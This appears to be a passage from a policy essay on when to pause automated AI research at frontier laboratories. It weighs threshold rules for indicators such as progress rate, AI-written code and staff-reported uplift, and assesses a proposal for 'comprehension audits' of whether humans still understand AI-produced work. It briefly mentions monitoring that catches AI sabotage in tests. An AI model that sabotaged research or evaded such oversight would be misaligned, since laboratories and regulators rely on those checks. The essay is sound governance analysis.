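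A line can also shift the burden of proof, as the EU's presumption of systemic risk does. A regulator who wants a pause has to show that it is necessary until the laboratory crosses the line, and then the laboratory has to show that it isn't. The measurements are too imprecise for the laboratory to prove that its progress rate is below the line, but it could prove that it has good protections, such as security against theft and monitoring that catches sabotage in tests. Davidson's 2025 proposal worked this way, requiring a pause only from laboratories without such protections.

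Under comply-or-explain, crossing the line triggers a default response, but the laboratory may depart from it if it publishes its reasons, much as national authorities may depart from the Basel guide. The danger is that a laboratory could give the same reason every quarter. For example, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to stop training partly because competitors had made no such promise, and it could repeat that reason indefinitely. An explanation should expire after a quarter or two, and the evaluator should state publicly whether it agrees.

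The remaining option is to count withheld data as a reading over its threshold. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a paper from October 2026, describes a version that would suit a trigger. If an audit meeting doesn't happen in time, the work under audit is put on hold as if it had failed, but only until the meeting takes place. A laboratory under such a rule can end the penalty at any time by handing over the data.

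### Five public figures and some thresholds

By mid-November 2026, Anthropic and METR had published something on each of five indicators. The thresholds below are illustrative. The threshold of 2 is Anthropic's own, the threshold of 10 is Cotra's rough estimate of the uplift needed to double progress, and the others are round numbers. The last column gives a lower and a higher threshold that someone might reasonably have chosen instead.

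| Indicator | Public reading | Threshold | Reading ÷ threshold | Other thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress rate, from the AECI | 1.9× (1.5 to 2.8) | 2× | 0.95 | 1.5×, 2.5× |
| Research led by AI | 26% | 25% | 1.04 | 10%, 50% |
| Merged code written by AI | just over 80% | 75% | 1.07 | 50%, 90% |
| Uplift reported by staff | about 12× | 10× | 1.20 | 5×, 40× |
| Rise over a year in the share of computing power that runs models for research | none, since the published split covers one week | 50% | missing | none tried |

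Redwood Research guesses that an uplift of 5 would double progress, while Anthropic's own estimate implied 40 if its staff survey was right. Redwood Research also understands the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to imply about 8. The reported uplift of 12 would exceed both 5 and 8.

The code threshold is the hardest to defend. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert the share of AI-written code into a speedup. The share also depends on whether one counts throwaway scripts.

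The readings come from different months: the code reading is from May and the uplift reading is from October. A real trigger would need all of its readings from the same quarter.

### What each rule would have reported

Even with a plain trigger at 2, the result depends on how one reads the estimate. The central estimate of 1.9 is below 2, but the upper bound of 2.8 is above it, and a cautious regulator might use the upper bound so that a laboratory can't benefit from poor measurement. Anthropic's policy also counts what the company expects. On that reading, the trigger had not yet fired in early November, when, as Cotra notes, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It fired on 10 November, when the company amended its filing again to say it had met the threshold.

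"Expect" can also refer to the statistical average of all the values the rate might have. METR's interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, which raises the average. If 1.9 is the median and each side of the interval is half of a bell curve, the average is almost exactly 2.0.

For the other rules, three possible thresholds for each of the four usable indicators make 3^4 = 81 combinations. The table gives the result with the main thresholds, then the number of combinations in which each rule fires. The counts depend on what the rule does with the missing reading:

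| Rule | Main thresholds | Fires, if missing counts as below | Fires, if missing counts as over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, central estimate | Does not fire | 27 of 81 | 27 of 81 |
| Line, upper bound | Fires | 81 of 81 | 81 of 81 |
| Line, company's expectation | Fires | at least 54 of 81 | at least 54 of 81 |
| Any one of five (OR) | Fires | 79 of 81 | 81 of 81 |
| 3-of-5 | Fires | 36 of 81 | 66 of 81 |
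| All five (AND) | Does not fire | 0 of 81 | 8 of 81 |

Anthropic's expectation passes lines of 1.5 and 2, but outsiders can't tell whether it would pass 2.5. With the main thresholds, an equally weighted sum of the four available readings is 1.06, which is enough to fire. The sum fires in 58 of the 81 threshold combinations, and the count is the same if the missing reading is set to exactly its threshold.

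The OR and AND results hardly change with the thresholds, but they aren't very informative. According to *Comprehension Audits*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. With the main thresholds, the OR rule would therefore fire for all three companies, regardless of their other readings. The AND rule can't fire while a reading is missing, unless it counts a missing reading against the company.

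With the main thresholds, the 3-of-5 rule fires only because the reading for AI-led research is 26% and its threshold is 25%. It would not have fired with a threshold of 27%. The missing reading matters even more, since counting it as over its threshold raises the number of combinations that fire from 36 to 66. It also isn't obvious that Anthropic withheld this reading, because the company did publish a split, though not one that could show a trend. A rule about withheld data would have to specify whether this counts as withholding.

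A single reading can trigger the weighted sum almost by itself. If the threshold for AI-led research is 10%, that reading is 2.6 times its threshold and the sum fires whatever the other thresholds are. The sum also fires whenever the uplift threshold is 5. These two cases account for 45 of the 58 combinations. The uplift figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, as Brinsa notes, so it shouldn't have this much influence on the alarm.

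How a rule treats uncertainty can matter as much as how many indicators it has. Replacing the single line on the central estimate with the 3-of-5 rule raises the number of combinations in which the rule fires from 27 to 36. Keeping the single line but applying it to the upper bound raises the number to 81. If the 3-of-5 rule uses the upper bound for only the progress rate, it fires in 60 combinations instead of 36. A law that named five indicators without saying which part of an interval to use would leave one of its most important choices to whoever applied it.

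The central estimate isn't fixed either. In a LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards, and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted quite well. On that fit, the slope would be well below a trigger set at 2 times the earlier one, unless the rule counted the jump as part of the pace. METR's estimate of 1.9 corresponds to about 29 points a year, so reaching 2 would take only about 1.5 more points a year. Two of the unreleased models appear to be other versions of models that Anthropic released, and dprkay notes that their scores differ from those of the released versions by 1.6 to 1.7 points.

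The hybrid's low line would have fired earliest among the rules that use the progress rate. Mowshowitz recalls that the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, published about six weeks before his November article, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. That estimate would have required a report and evaluator access in late September, with the panel's decision due in late December. The line would also have fired on dprkay's figure of 1.63, but not on the 1.4 that METR got by including other developers' models.

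Nobody can say what the panel would have decided. It could have seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted and looked at trends as well as levels. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps does nearly all of it by the end of that year. A panel that believed that forecast would want protections in place well before AI-led research reached 50%.

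The thresholds were chosen after the readings were known, which seriously weakens this exercise. Choosing 27% instead of 25% would have been just as easy and would have made the 3-of-5 rule look cautious. Trying 81 combinations helps a little, but hindsight also shaped the range of thresholds, and the combinations aren't equally plausible. Nobody can score the results as hits or false alarms either, because nobody knows whether Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 was dangerous. A fair test would require publishing the thresholds now and applying them to several laboratories' readings in 2027.

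### A gate based on human understanding

*Comprehension Audits* starts from this difficulty with thresholds. It objects that metrics like the 14 that Chan and colleagues proposed don't answer the basic question "what value of metrics indicates excessive risk?" It also cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, many of whom took the risk from automated research seriously but doubted that anyone could define a useful red line. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion.

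The paper's alternative is to test whether people still understand the research that AI does for them. An audit resembles a thesis defence:

1. Auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the laboratory trains a model. They choose some at random and others because something looks wrong.
2. They call in the people responsible at short notice, for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes.
3. Those people explain the design, what the code does and why they made the main decisions, without AI's help. At least one of them must be able to answer on each important point. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully can.
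4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the team must pause the work and any release that depends on it until it has fixed the problem. Repeated failures can cost the team its authority to release anything.

The auditors grade what people understood when they approved the work, so cramming beforehand shouldn't count.

The paper calculates how many random audits it would take to notice a general loss of understanding. If a fraction f of all work would fail, and failures are independent, then

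chance of at least one failure in n audits = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 25% of a laboratory's work would fail an audit, 17 audits a quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But the chance is still 58% at a laboratory where only 5% would fail, so a single failure is weak evidence about the laboratory as a whole. A rule requiring at least three failures in 17 audits would distinguish the two laboratories much better, firing 84% of the time at the worse one and 5% of the time at the better one.

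This is another k-of-n rule, so someone has to choose the three, decide how little understanding counts as a failure, and decide whether 5% or 25% is a tolerable rate. The paper would put such thresholds in each laboratory's own safety framework. Its objection to the other metrics therefore also applies to its own escalation rule. The objection applies less to the gate on individual pieces of work, because one failure stops one piece of work and nobody has to pick a number for the whole company.

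The audits also don't measure acceleration, so a laboratory that tripled its pace while its staff understood everything would pass them all. But the audits could still limit the pace indirectly. If a team can properly understand ten pieces of work a month and its AI agents produce thirty, about two-thirds of random audits would fail, and the team would have to slow down or drop some of the work. Anthropic's automation index wouldn't show this problem, because AI "leads" a task if a person supervises, corrects and approves the work, whether or not that person understands it.

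If AI could check AI research reliably, this limit would slow useful work for no benefit. The paper responds that nobody has yet shown that AI review is good enough to replace human understanding. That is fair for now, but the argument would weaken as evidence for AI review improved.

There is some indirect evidence that reviewers understand code less thoroughly than before. The paper examined code from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the others. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. The comparison is rough because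 the figures don't cover exactly the same contributions, and a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it.

Gaming is less of a problem for the audits than for most indicators, because the easiest honest way to pass one is to have someone understand the work. The bigger problem is that no laboratory has tried them. The paper acknowledges that its grading standards are immature and that the few qualified outside auditors mostly depend on the laboratories for access.

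So the gate would have reported nothing in autumn 2026. We have only anecdotes about what it might have found. One Anthropic employee described realising, on days when everything breaks, that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

The paper proposes a pilot with no power to stop any work, which is sensible while the grading is untested. The audits could also be part of the low-effort step in a hybrid trigger. Seventeen ninety-minute meetings would take about 26 hours a quarter, plus the auditors' preparation. A panel deciding on a pause would learn something from the audits that none of the five public figures measures.
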